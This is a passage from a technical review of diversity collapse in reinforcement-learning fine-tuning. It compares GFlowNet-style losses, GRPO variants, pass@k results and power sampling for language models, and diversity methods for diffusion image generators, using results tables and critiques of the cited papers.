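Like Bartoldson and colleagues, GFlowRL estimates log Z from the answers sampled for each prompt (16 in the listed settings). It has no separate network for log Z, and the gradient does not pass through the estimate.

For each answer, the method then computes a flow gap:

g = log Z + (1/n) log [π_old(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] − r/β

Here π_old is the copy of the policy that produced the samples. An answer should become more likely if its gap is negative and less likely if it is positive. Suppose half the answers are correct, the policy still equals the reference model, and β is 1/8, the default. The estimate of log Z is then the average of r/β, which is 4, so the gap is −4 for correct answers and 4 for wrong ones. GFlowRL limits these gaps so that a few answers with extreme gaps cannot dominate an update. Removing the limits lowered the 7B model's average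 accuracy from 40.9% to 37.0% and made the average gradient six times as large.

The limits are asymmetric, and are tighter for negative gaps than for positive ones. Liu and colleagues say that this lets training raise the probability of under-sampled correct answers more aggressively. But with the signs in their formula, those answers have negative gaps, so the limits make training raise their probability less aggressively.

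The limits may also disable the part of the loss that matches a distribution. The listed training settings include clipping bounds of 0.2 and 0.28. If these apply to the flow gap, the gaps in the example become −0.2 and 0.28. Early in training, every group of 16 that contains both correct and wrong answers would have these same two values. Every correct answer would then get the same push, however likely it already was, as in ordinary reward maximisation.

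The table compares average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks. The two Qwen3 models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 74.5 | 75.8 | diverged | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.3 | 82.4 | diverged | 83.4 |

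GFlowRL is clearly more stable than FlowRL at large scale. On the largest model, it reached its score in 30 training steps, compared with 100 for GRPO. But the 7B and 32B scores for GRPO and FlowRL come from Zhu and colleagues' published results. Those runs used groups of eight, and the evaluation used different sampling settings from those Liu and colleagues list. Some of GFlowRL's lead on these two models may therefore come from the settings.

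On programming, GFlowRL brought the 7B model to a Codeforces rating of 1646 and a 14-billion-parameter model to 2048. At 14B, FlowRL reached 1904, and DeepCoder, which used an improved version of GRPO, reached 1936. With 16 attempts at each of 408 problems, the GFlowRL model solved 108 that DeepCoder did not and missed only 2 that DeepCoder solved.

This is a large gain in the number of problems solved, but it does not show that GFlowRL found more solutions to each problem. Liu and colleagues print outputs for five of the 108 problems. In all five, DeepCoder's output is unfinished reasoning or contains no working program. DeepCoder may have failed because it did not finish its answers, rather than because its range of strategies was narrow.

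To measure diversity, the team used the same 1-to-5 instructions with a different judge model, o4-mini. GFlowRL scored 3.93, FlowRL 2.64, GRPO 1.21 and PPO 1.15. A score of 4 means only 4 to 6 of the 16 solutions share the most common approach, so the difference from GRPO is far too large to dismiss as noise. But this judge also rated wrong solutions along with correct ones. The scores are good evidence that GFlowRL's attempts look more varied, but weak evidence that it covers more correct methods.

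### FlowRL on a grid with known modes

Sinha and colleagues tested FlowRL on a problem where they knew the correct distribution. A policy starts in one corner of a grid and at each step either increases one coordinate or stops. The two-dimensional version has four equally good regions, and the four-dimensional version has 16. All the methods had an entropy bonus.

In two dimensions, GRPO and FlowRL both put most of their probability on a single region. Their ℓ1 distance from the target was 0.028 each, compared with 0.003 for IPS-GRPO, which divides rewards by outcome frequency. These figures must be averages over grid cells, because a total distance of 0.028 would mean an almost perfect match. In four dimensions, IPS-GRPO's advantage was much smaller, with a distance of 0.00037 compared with 0.00052 for both GRPO and FlowRL.

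The test may be unfair to FlowRL. Its loss has no backward policy because each text has only one trajectory, but many paths can lead to the same grid cell. For example, if an eight-by-eight grid has good cells at (1, 1), (1, 6), (6, 1) and (6, 6), counting from zero, the policy can reach them by 2, 7, 7 and 924 paths. If FlowRL's published loss made all paths to good cells equally likely, 98% of the samples from these four cells would come from the last one. FlowRL could appear to collapse even if it matched its own target exactly.

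Language models do not have this problem when each text counts as a separate object. Even so, Sinha and colleagues found no clear advantage for FlowRL over GRPO when they fine-tuned a language model on puzzles with countable solutions. That result is more relevant to language models than the grid result, and it is consistent with how similar the two methods' updates are.

### Loss of plasticity and weak credit

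Other teams have observed collapse when training language models with more conventional GFlowNet losses. In *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to rewrite prompts for an image generator. The reward combined the image's visual appeal with its relevance to the original prompt, and the target included the reference model. With plain trajectory balance, the rewritten prompts became more alike during training.

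The team noticed that a growing share of the network's neurons became dormant, or hardly active on any input. They argue that this loss of plasticity made it harder for the model to learn new patterns. They also blame weak credit assignment, since the reward arrives only after the whole prompt and barely indicates which words helped.

PAG makes three changes. It periodically resets the last layer of the network that estimates flows, replays past prompts with high rewards, and uses the reference model's token probabilities to provide a training signal at every step. Diversity, measured as the average embedding distance on one set of prompts, was 0.32 with all three changes, 0.27 without the resets, 0.22 without replay and 0.16 without the step-by-step signal. Step-by-step credit assignment therefore mattered more than the resets, and the ablation only modestly supports the explanation based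 on dormant neurons.

Even the plain GFlowNet, trained with trajectory balance, produced more varied prompts than PPO, the reward maximiser. With one reward function, diversity was 0.14 before reward training, 0.02 after PPO, 0.20 after trajectory balance and 0.29 after PAG. With another, the figures were 0.14, 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, in the same order. This is some of the better evidence for proportional samplers, because trajectory balance also achieved higher rewards than PPO with both reward functions. However, Yun and colleagues generated the prompts with beam search, which looks for the most probable texts, so the diversity scores do not measure how varied random samples would be.

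### Prefix collapse and the choice of replayed samples

*Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (Wang, Lu and Wang, March 2026) describes two further forms of collapse. In prefix collapse, most outputs begin with the same few tokens and differ only later. In length bias, outputs become systematically too short or too long. When the researchers used trajectory balance to train a one-billion-parameter Llama model to complete molecules with up to 15 tokens, 86% of the valid outputs had five tokens or fewer.

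They attribute these problems to weak credit for early tokens and to replay that keeps reinforcing a small set of successful samples. Their loss, RapTB, keeps trajectory balance for the whole text and adds a loss for each prefix. The added loss uses an estimated reward for each prefix, based on the scores of that prefix and its later continuations in the same text. This provides a signal at every step but moves the optimum slightly away from exact proportional sampling.

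A second change, called SubM, selects which past samples stay in the replay buffer. The selected set combines high rewards, a range of lengths and good coverage of the different kinds of sample available. With both changes, only 9% of valid molecules had five tokens or fewer.

In the most informative test, the model had to write arithmetic expressions equal to 24. About 6,400 expressions are correct under the task's rules, so the team could count how many of them the model produced. The table shows the number of distinct correct expressions, with accuracy in brackets.

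| Samples in the replay buffer | Trajectory balance | RapTB |
|---|---|---|
| Past samples with high rewards | 5 (100%) | 247 (99%) |
| Past samples selected by SubM | 642 (99.6%) | 1,337 (99.4%) |
| Samples from the full list of correct expressions | 5,198 (92%) | 5,221 (95%) |

With the same trajectory balance loss, the model produced either 5 correct expressions or more than 5,000, depending on which samples were replayed. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference, because the model with the worst coverage made no mistakes. RapTB helped considerably when the replay buffer came from the model's own discoveries, but made little difference when the buffer covered the whole answer set. A buffer that complete is unavailable in most real tasks, where finding the correct answers is the main difficulty.

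PPO and GRPO each found a single correct expression, but their accuracy was below 0.4%, so they had failed to learn the task and this result is weak evidence about coverage. The molecule experiment is a better comparison. The entropy of valid outputs was close to zero for PPO, 0.98 for GRPO and 2.50 for trajectory balance. But trajectory balance also had replayed samples, and its average reward was higher than either baseline's, which suggests that the reward maximisers had not trained well.

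Wang and colleagues blame replay of high-reward samples for collapse, whereas Yun and colleagues found that it increased diversity. Both can be right, because replay can stop a model from forgetting good outputs but can also fill the training data with near-copies of a few outputs. Its effect depends on how varied the stored samples are.

### Matching the targets and the samples

A decisive comparison would fine-tune the same language model with trajectory balance and with regularised reward maximisation on tasks such as these expressions, where a program can list every correct answer. Both methods would use the same rewards, reference model and KL strength, with the KL measured over whole texts and without length normalisation. Each would learn only from its own fresh samples. Their average gradients should then be the same up to a constant factor, so any consistent difference in coverage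 would have to come from noise, clipping or another detail of training.

The experimenters could then give both methods the same replay buffer, using importance weights for the reward maximiser. If trajectory balance covered more answers only in these runs, its advantage would come from how it uses old samples. In a third set of runs, they would remove the reference model from the GFlowNet's target and use an entropy bonus to give the reward maximiser the same target. If both methods then covered more answers, that would show that the target matters more than the loss.

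Each comparison would need several random seeds, the same number of samples and models with similar accuracy. The main measure would be the recovery rate among correct answers. The ℓ1 distance from the target would be a check on whether the sampler produces those answers in the right proportions.

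## What concentration costs and what it buys

One argument for concentration is that most people who ask a language model a question read only one answer, so training should move probability toward reliable answers, and losing some variety matters little. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) supports this with results from a hard graph-colouring task, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 12% of puzzles at the first attempt before reward training and 96% afterwards. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both versions solved all of them. If the original model had the same 12% chance on every puzzle, it would need about 25 attempts at each to reach 96%, and the user would need a way to recognise the correct answer.

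The defence is weaker when answers are easy to check. A programmer can run unit tests on a hundred candidate programs, and a proof checker can reject any number of failed proofs. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) argues that ordinary users also prompt a model several times and pick a good response. In these cases, pass@k matters more than pass@1. Losing some of the correct answers to a problem need not lower pass@k, as long as the combined probability of the others rises. The dispute is about problems that the model could solve before training and no longer can.

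### Problems lost after reward training

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% with 128 attempts per problem. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. The same pattern appeared in programming and visual reasoning.

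The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, without a KL penalty. Each cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@256, in percent.

| Training steps | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

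On held-out problems, the first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. The decline in pass@256 is also less universal than the paper suggests. In its comparison of six algorithms, all the trained models had a higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, and three had a slightly higher pass@256 on the held-out problems.

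Wu and colleagues counted the questions each model gained and lost through training. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples for most mathematics problems and counted a question as solved if at least one sample was correct. Their main test case, ProRL-1.5B-v1, gained 36 questions and lost 163, out of about 3,400. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 and lost 175, and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 16 and lost 23. Two runs of the same model would also differ on some questions, but those differences should balance out on average. Losses exceeded gains for all eight trained models.

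Supervised training from the same starting model did better on this measure. On 675 olympiad problems with 256 samples each, it gained 49 problems and lost 25, while DAPO, the GRPO variant described earlier, gained 25 and lost 61. Supervised training uses worked solutions, which contain far more information than a right-or-wrong reward. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every k they tested.

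### Longer training and lucky guesses

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argued that earlier experiments were too short and covered too narrow a range of tasks to show what reinforcement learning can do. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on more varied tasks, using a KL penalty and periodically resetting the reference model. The resets let training continue, but each one also makes any earlier narrowing of the model's outputs part of the new reference.

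Four of the eight people who wrote *ProRL* also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, which tested the resulting models. ProRL-1.5B-v1 kept its lead over the base model on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of samples tested. For the second version, 39 of the 48 newly solved questions were outside mathematics. These results support the claim that varied training can make new problems solvable, but they do not show a net expansion in what the model can solve, since both versions lost more questions than they gained. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%.

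Another reply is that large values of k reward guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time, and 8,192 would almost always include it. Models do not guess uniformly, but a base model with scattered answers can still get credit by chance.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as successful only if its answer was correct and a judge model accepted its reasoning. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k, the number of attempts per problem, up to 1,024. The difference was small on MATH500 and AMC 2023, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

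The paper also proves that GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely on average if sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. The reward still reinforces flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Late in the team's training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but many of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

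Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six they could classify. Base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where a correct answer is hard to guess because the program must pass a full set of unit tests. A judge may also reject terse but valid reasoning, which would favour the trained model.

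### Why the optimum cannot lower pass@k

The exact optimum of KL-regularised training cannot explain these losses. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly with probability p₀, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The target then multiplies the probability of every correct answer by

exp(1/β) / (p₀ exp(1/β) + 1 − p₀) = 1 / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) exp(−1/β))

The denominator on the right is below 1 unless the reference model is always correct, so the factor is above 1 and each correct answer becomes more likely to be sampled. In the four-answer example with a small β, the factor is 1.43 for each of A, B and C. Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and p has risen, pass@k rises at every k.

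The argument also applies before the policy reaches the optimum. The regularised objective starts at p₀ because the policy starts as the reference model, where the KL divergence is zero. If each prompt had its own parameters and training followed the exact gradient, the objective would never fall, so accuracy on that prompt would always be at least p₀ + β KL. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a similar result and concludes that pass@k can fall below the base model's only if prompts share strategies.

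A fall in pass@k on a training prompt must therefore come from imperfect optimisation, such as noisy estimates from small groups, or from updates for other prompts interfering. Leaving out the KL penalty removes a constraint that could limit the fall, but does not cause it by itself, since a policy that always answers correctly has a pass@k of 1. The runs in the table had no penalty, and their pass@256 fell even on the training problems. Adding a penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which the target cannot explain either.

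Interference is likely to be worst on hard prompts. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and GRPO gets no reward signal from them, while updates for easier prompts still change the shared parameters. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that most of its method's advantage came from avoiding losses on prompts with a correct but uncommon answer. Repeated sampling is most useful on such prompts, though the evidence comes from one model family and two benchmarks.

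Liu's model of interference treats the policy as a fixed mixture of strategies. Suppose one strategy solves 80% of problems, another solves the remaining 20%, and the policy uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@100 is almost 100%. If training makes the policy use the first strategy 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to 79% and pass@100 falls to 93%. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that solves some prompts, any gain in pass@1 must reduce success on at least one prompt.

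From this, Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". But in the model, the mixture is the same for every prompt and the strategies never improve. A policy that learned which strategy suits which problem would solve every problem at the first attempt, with no loss at any k. The loss in the theorem comes from failing to learn this matching, and experiments are needed to show whether real networks fail to learn it.

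Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, provide evidence that the losses are partly avoidable. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of mathematics problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth epoch would have kept most of the gain in pass@1 and avoided this drop in pass@256.

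They also trained only on problems where all eight samples were wrong, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Updates on these problems can only lower the probability of wrong answers, so any later success must come from answers the model could already produce or from what it learns on other problems.

### Anchored policy optimisation

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li et al., ICML 2026) attributes the narrowing to a process it calls recursive space contraction. Reinforcing a correct path lowers the probability of the alternatives. Punishing a wrong path does not restore them, because most of the probability it releases goes to paths that are already likely. In the four-answer example, a gradient step of size 1 that lowers the log-probability of D raises the logits of A, B and C by 0.60, 0.06 and 0.04. As a result, A goes from 10 times as likely as B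 to 17 times. The paper describes a suppressed path as unrecoverable, which is too strong, because a softmax policy gives every text a nonzero probability.

The method leaves updates on correct answers unchanged. When an answer is wrong, it lowers the probability of each sampled token and raises the combined probability of the reference model's eight most likely tokens at that position, excluding the sampled token. A KL penalty, by contrast, also resists increases in the probability of correct answers.

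The table shows average pass@1 and then average pass@k on five mathematics benchmarks, with k = 256 on three of them and 16 on the other two.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 / 71.9 | 27.7 / 77.0 | 18.8 / 55.1 |
| GRPO | 42.7 / 70.6 | 48.7 / 76.6 | 25.1 / 43.8 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 37.8 / 72.9 | 44.5 / 75.1 | 22.0 / 47.0 |
| Anchored | 43.6 / 73.4 | 50.7 / 78.1 | 25.5 / 47.1 |

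On the two Qwen models, anchoring improved pass@1 over GRPO and raised pass@k slightly above the base model's. These margins are small, since one extra AIME problem adds 0.7 points to the average. Llama lost far more coverage under GRPO. Anchoring recovered only about 3 of the 11 points, no more than the KL penalty did, but unlike the penalty, it did not lower accuracy.

The method's effect may be limited because the gradient of the tokens' combined probability raises each token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative again gains most. The method protects the reference model's likely tokens as a group but does not correct an imbalance among them.

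### Old skills and new problems

Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only sharpens old ones depends partly on what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that when a model becomes slightly more reliable at steps it can already do, it can start to solve long problems that it almost never solved before. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it completes the solution about once in 70,000 attempts, and the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is only 1.5%. At 98% per step, a single attempt succeeds 36% of the time.

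*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the other side, finding that training improves behaviour by changing the final output distribution while leaving the model's internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors largely unchanged. This is evidence about how training improves performance on one kind of task, and it does not establish a limit on which problems a trained model can solve.

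The pass@k experiments cover open models with at most 32 billion parameters, most of them trained on short mathematics and programming problems, so they cannot establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. By late 2026, frontier systems had proved long-open mathematical conjectures, including the 1991 local smoothing conjecture. These proofs do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because frontier systems differ from the small models in their pretraining, reward training and amount of search. Still, we cannot infer what frontier systems can discover from a 7-billion-parameter model's losses on AIME.

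### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If accuracy came only from reward training, some loss of coverage might be unavoidable. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested an alternative that uses no training, reward or answer checker. They sampled texts in proportion to p(y)⁴, where p(y) is the base model's probability of text y. This favours texts that already have a high probability under the model.

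Raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose one first token leads to a single text with probability 0.4, and another leads to two texts with probability 0.3 each. Raising the text probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing gives the first token a probability of 0.61, because it leads to the most likely text. Sampling at a temperature of ¼ gives it a probability of only 0.16, because the other token is more likely at the first step, with a total probability of 0.6.

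Nobody can normalise p(y)⁴ over all texts, so the algorithm uses a Markov chain, a sequence of random revisions. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position, and rewrites everything after it. It accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the old and new versions are. After ten proposed revisions, it adds the next block. The table gives single-attempt accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

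| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics, which GRPO was trained on, and beat it on programming. On MATH500, power sampling's pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large k. At least on this benchmark, a large gain in accuracy did not require a loss of coverage.

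The sampler uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, so comparing it with a vote among nine ordinary answers would be fairer. Low temperature alone, which uses no extra tokens, accounts for 77% of the sampler's gain over ordinary sampling on MATH500.

It is also unclear why diversity survived, since the power distribution is very concentrated. In the four-answer example, it would give A 94%, the wrong answer D 6%, and B and C together about 0.01%. Over texts of several hundred tokens, the fourth power would favour the most likely texts even more strongly. Ten revisions per block may be too few to reach that distribution, in which case some of the diversity comes from stopping early.

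Later results are mixed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the same method to Qwen3-4B-Base. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, accuracy was 10.0% with both ordinary and power sampling, and 11.1% when the model always chose the most likely token. On all 120 AIME problems tested, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) reports better results when the rewrites start where the model is most uncertain about the next token, instead of at random positions.

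A training method can also combine accuracy with diversity in simple settings. In the path-finding task described earlier, Wang, Shen and colleagues replaced the policy gradient with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible step. When they rewarded individual steps, the model reached full training accuracy and kept its variety of routes.

### Training for pass@k

If users will draw k answers and keep a correct one, developers can train for that directly by giving each group of k samples a reward of 1 if any of them is correct. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) extends the idea to graded rewards by using the highest reward in the group. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), reinforcement learning researchers optimised the best of several trials before anyone applied the idea to language models.

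For a prompt that the model solves with probability p, the gradient is

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p

*RSPO* (2025) uses this weight to explain why further training on a solved prompt is redundant. With k = 10, the weight is 9.1 at a success rate of 1% and 0.02 at 50%. Training therefore concentrates on prompts that the model rarely solves.

The weight in pass@k training, like the one Plyusov and colleagues put on hard prompts, changes only how fast the policy moves on a single prompt, so a common correct answer still becomes more likely relative to a rare one. Pass@k training mainly preserves the range of problems the model can solve and does much less to preserve the variety of answers to each problem.

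Training for pass@k can also make the first answer worse. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the gradients for pass@k and pass@1, averaged over prompts, can conflict, because extra weight on hard prompts can damage performance on easier ones. With the two strategies from the earlier example, the best policy for pass@10 uses the first strategy 54% of the time. It solves 99.9% of problems within ten attempts but only 52% on the first attempt. A policy that always uses the first strategy solves 80%, however many attempts it gets.

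## Evidence from image and molecule generators

People who generate images or design molecules usually want many different outputs, so they notice a loss of variety quickly. Researchers in both fields have tested several of the methods described so far.

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of perhaps 50 steps. It learns to reverse a fixed process that gradually adds noise to real images. Each step usually draws a slightly cleaner image from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction, so the sequence of noisy images is a trajectory and the final image is its outcome. Flow matching models are similar but follow a deterministic path from noise to image, so developers add randomness to each step to train them with GRPO.

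The reward usually comes from a model trained on human preferences between images. Such models tend to score smooth, glossy pictures too highly, regardless of the prompt. Fine-tuning reinforces this bias, so even prompts for dim light or black and white start to produce bright, glossy images.

### Uniform style across prompts

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this pattern preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026. They introduce DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, art styles, layouts or tones.

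The benchmark has four measures. Face similarity is the mean cosine similarity between embeddings of the generated faces. Style coverage estimates the share of a collection of real paintings that the generated images match, relative to a second set of real paintings. Layout variety is one minus the overlap in object positions between images for the same prompt. Tonal variety is the sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

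The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, after training on a reward model called HPS-v2.1. Lower face similarity means more variety.

| Training | Reward | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
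| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO, an adaptation of GRPO to flow matching, reached the highest reward but lost the most variety. When 20 human raters chose which of the five models best showed the requested range of tones, they picked the original model 26.7% of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

Adding a score for how well the image matches the prompt to the reward reduced most of the losses in diversity. Flow-GRPO's style coverage rose from 0.044 to 0.133 and its tonal variety from 0.168 to 0.316. DanceGRPO's tonal variety also improved, but its style coverage fell slightly, to 0.108.

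D²-Align, the paper's method, corrects the reward directly. HPS-v2.1 scores an image by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the prompt's. Chen, Hu and their team noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image. They learn a correction instead of choosing such words by hand. The correction is a single vector that shifts every prompt embedding, trained to raise the average score of the original model's images. They then freeze the vector and train the generator on the resulting score. This probably works because the generator has less to gain by moving away from the images it already makes.

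The amount of training differed between methods. D²-Align and SRPO trained the generator for 20 steps using the reward's gradient, while the two GRPO methods trained it for 300 steps without the gradient. But with the combined reward, Flow-GRPO matched D²-Align's HPS-v2.1 score in the table (0.343), and its images were still less varied on all four measures.

### Variety within one prompt

Three of the four DivGenBench measures compare images from different prompts. A model could do well on them and still draw nearly the same picture each time it receives a given prompt. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, also at CVPR 2026, address this problem. They treat the images for one prompt as a mixture of visual modes and argue that a mode's share w of the samples changes at the rate

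dw/dt = w × (the mode's average reward − the average reward of all samples)

Under natural gradient dynamics, only the mode with the highest reward survives, although modes with equal rewards keep their proportions relative to each other. Image rewards are graded and exact ties are rare, so the argument that training collapses to one mode is stronger for image generators than for models trained on verifiable rewards.

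The team also found that the early denoising steps largely determine how varied the images are. When samples shared their early steps and separated later, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. The usual KL penalty is weakest at these early steps because, at each step, it equals the squared distance between the predictions of the policy and the reference model, divided by twice the variance of the added noise, which is largest early on.

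DiverseGRPO drops the division and penalises only the first four steps. Without the division, the penalty is not a KL divergence, so the objective no longer has the target G, proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). DiverseGRPO also groups the images for each prompt into clusters and gives every image a bonus proportional to √(N/n), where N is the number of images for that prompt and n is the size of the image's cluster. With 16 images, this factor is 4 for an image alone in its cluster and 1.15 for one in a cluster of 12. Unlike inverse probability scaling, which multiplies the reward, this bonus also goes to images that are unusual because they are bad.

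When Stable Diffusion 3.5 was trained on the PickScore reward, the mean visual distance between images was 0.152 with DiverseGRPO and 0.128 with Flow-GRPO, while the PickScores were almost identical. Across three combinations of model and reward, DiverseGRPO increased diversity by 14% to 19% relative to Flow-GRPO. Diversity still declined during training with DiverseGRPO, but more slowly than with Flow-GRPO.

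These gains are hard to interpret for two reasons. The team measured visual distance with DreamSim, a model of human similarity judgments, and also used DreamSim to form the clusters for the bonus, so it trained on much the same measure it reports, although other measures improved too. It also ran Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, because the penalty slowed the rise in quality, so the experiment does not show that the new penalty is better than the usual one. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes further remedies, including a reward that penalises similar faces within a single picture.

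### GFlowNets for diffusion models

GFlowNets can be applied to diffusion with few changes. The partial object is a noisy image together with its step number, the policy is the denoising step, and the backward policy is the known process that adds noise. If x′ is the image that follows x, the detailed balance condition is

P_F(x′ | x) F(x) = P_B(x | x′) F(x′)

and the flow F of a finished image is its reward.

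Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, take the logarithm of both sides of the condition and differentiate with respect to the image. At each step, the loss then compares two vectors the size of the image instead of two numbers, and it can use the gradient of the reward, which indicates how to change each part of the image to raise the score. For fine-tuning, they subtract the same condition for the original model. This cancels the terms for adding noise, and the target is again π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β), where r is the reward model's score.

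The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained for up to 200 updates, with a model of aesthetic quality providing the reward. Diversity is measured with DreamSim and multiplied by 100. The last column measures distance from the original model's images. This distance is 216 even for the original model because of sampling noise.

| Method | Reward | Diversity | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
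| None | 5.83 | 35.9 | 216 |
| DDPO (policy gradient) | 6.68 | 33.0 | 312 |
| ReFL (reward gradient) | 9.53 | 8.2 | 1,765 |
| DRaFT-1 (reward gradient) | 10.16 | 4.2 | 1,665 |
| GFlowNet, reward only | 7.73 | 15.9 | 595 |
| GFlowNet, with original model | 7.20 | 19.4 | 1,065 |
| Gradient-informed GFlowNet | 7.90 | 29.7 | 317 |

The gradient-informed GFlowNet kept most of the original variety, but its reward rose only about half as much as with ReFL or DRaFT. A comparison of the final models therefore doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of how much each model changed. The paper also plots checkpoints from throughout training, and across these the GFlowNet had the better trade-off between reward and diversity. Its advantage was smaller with a reward based on human preferences, where its diversity was 24.4, compared with 19.0 for DRaFT-1, and its reward was slightly lower.

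The target cannot explain the advantage, because the other GFlowNet that includes the original model has the same form of target but lost more variety while gaining less reward. DDPO, an ordinary reward maximiser, also kept more variety than the two GFlowNets that do not use reward gradients, though it raised the reward less.

The target is also extremely narrow at the settings used. The values tested for aesthetic quality correspond to a KL strength β of 0.0001 to 0.0002. Even at 0.0002, an image that scores 0.01 higher than another would become e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times more likely relative to it. A model that reached this target would have very little variety left. The fine-tuned model stayed varied because training stopped far short of the target, and probably also because an extra penalty limited how much each update could change the model.

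### Relative trajectory balance and adjoint matching

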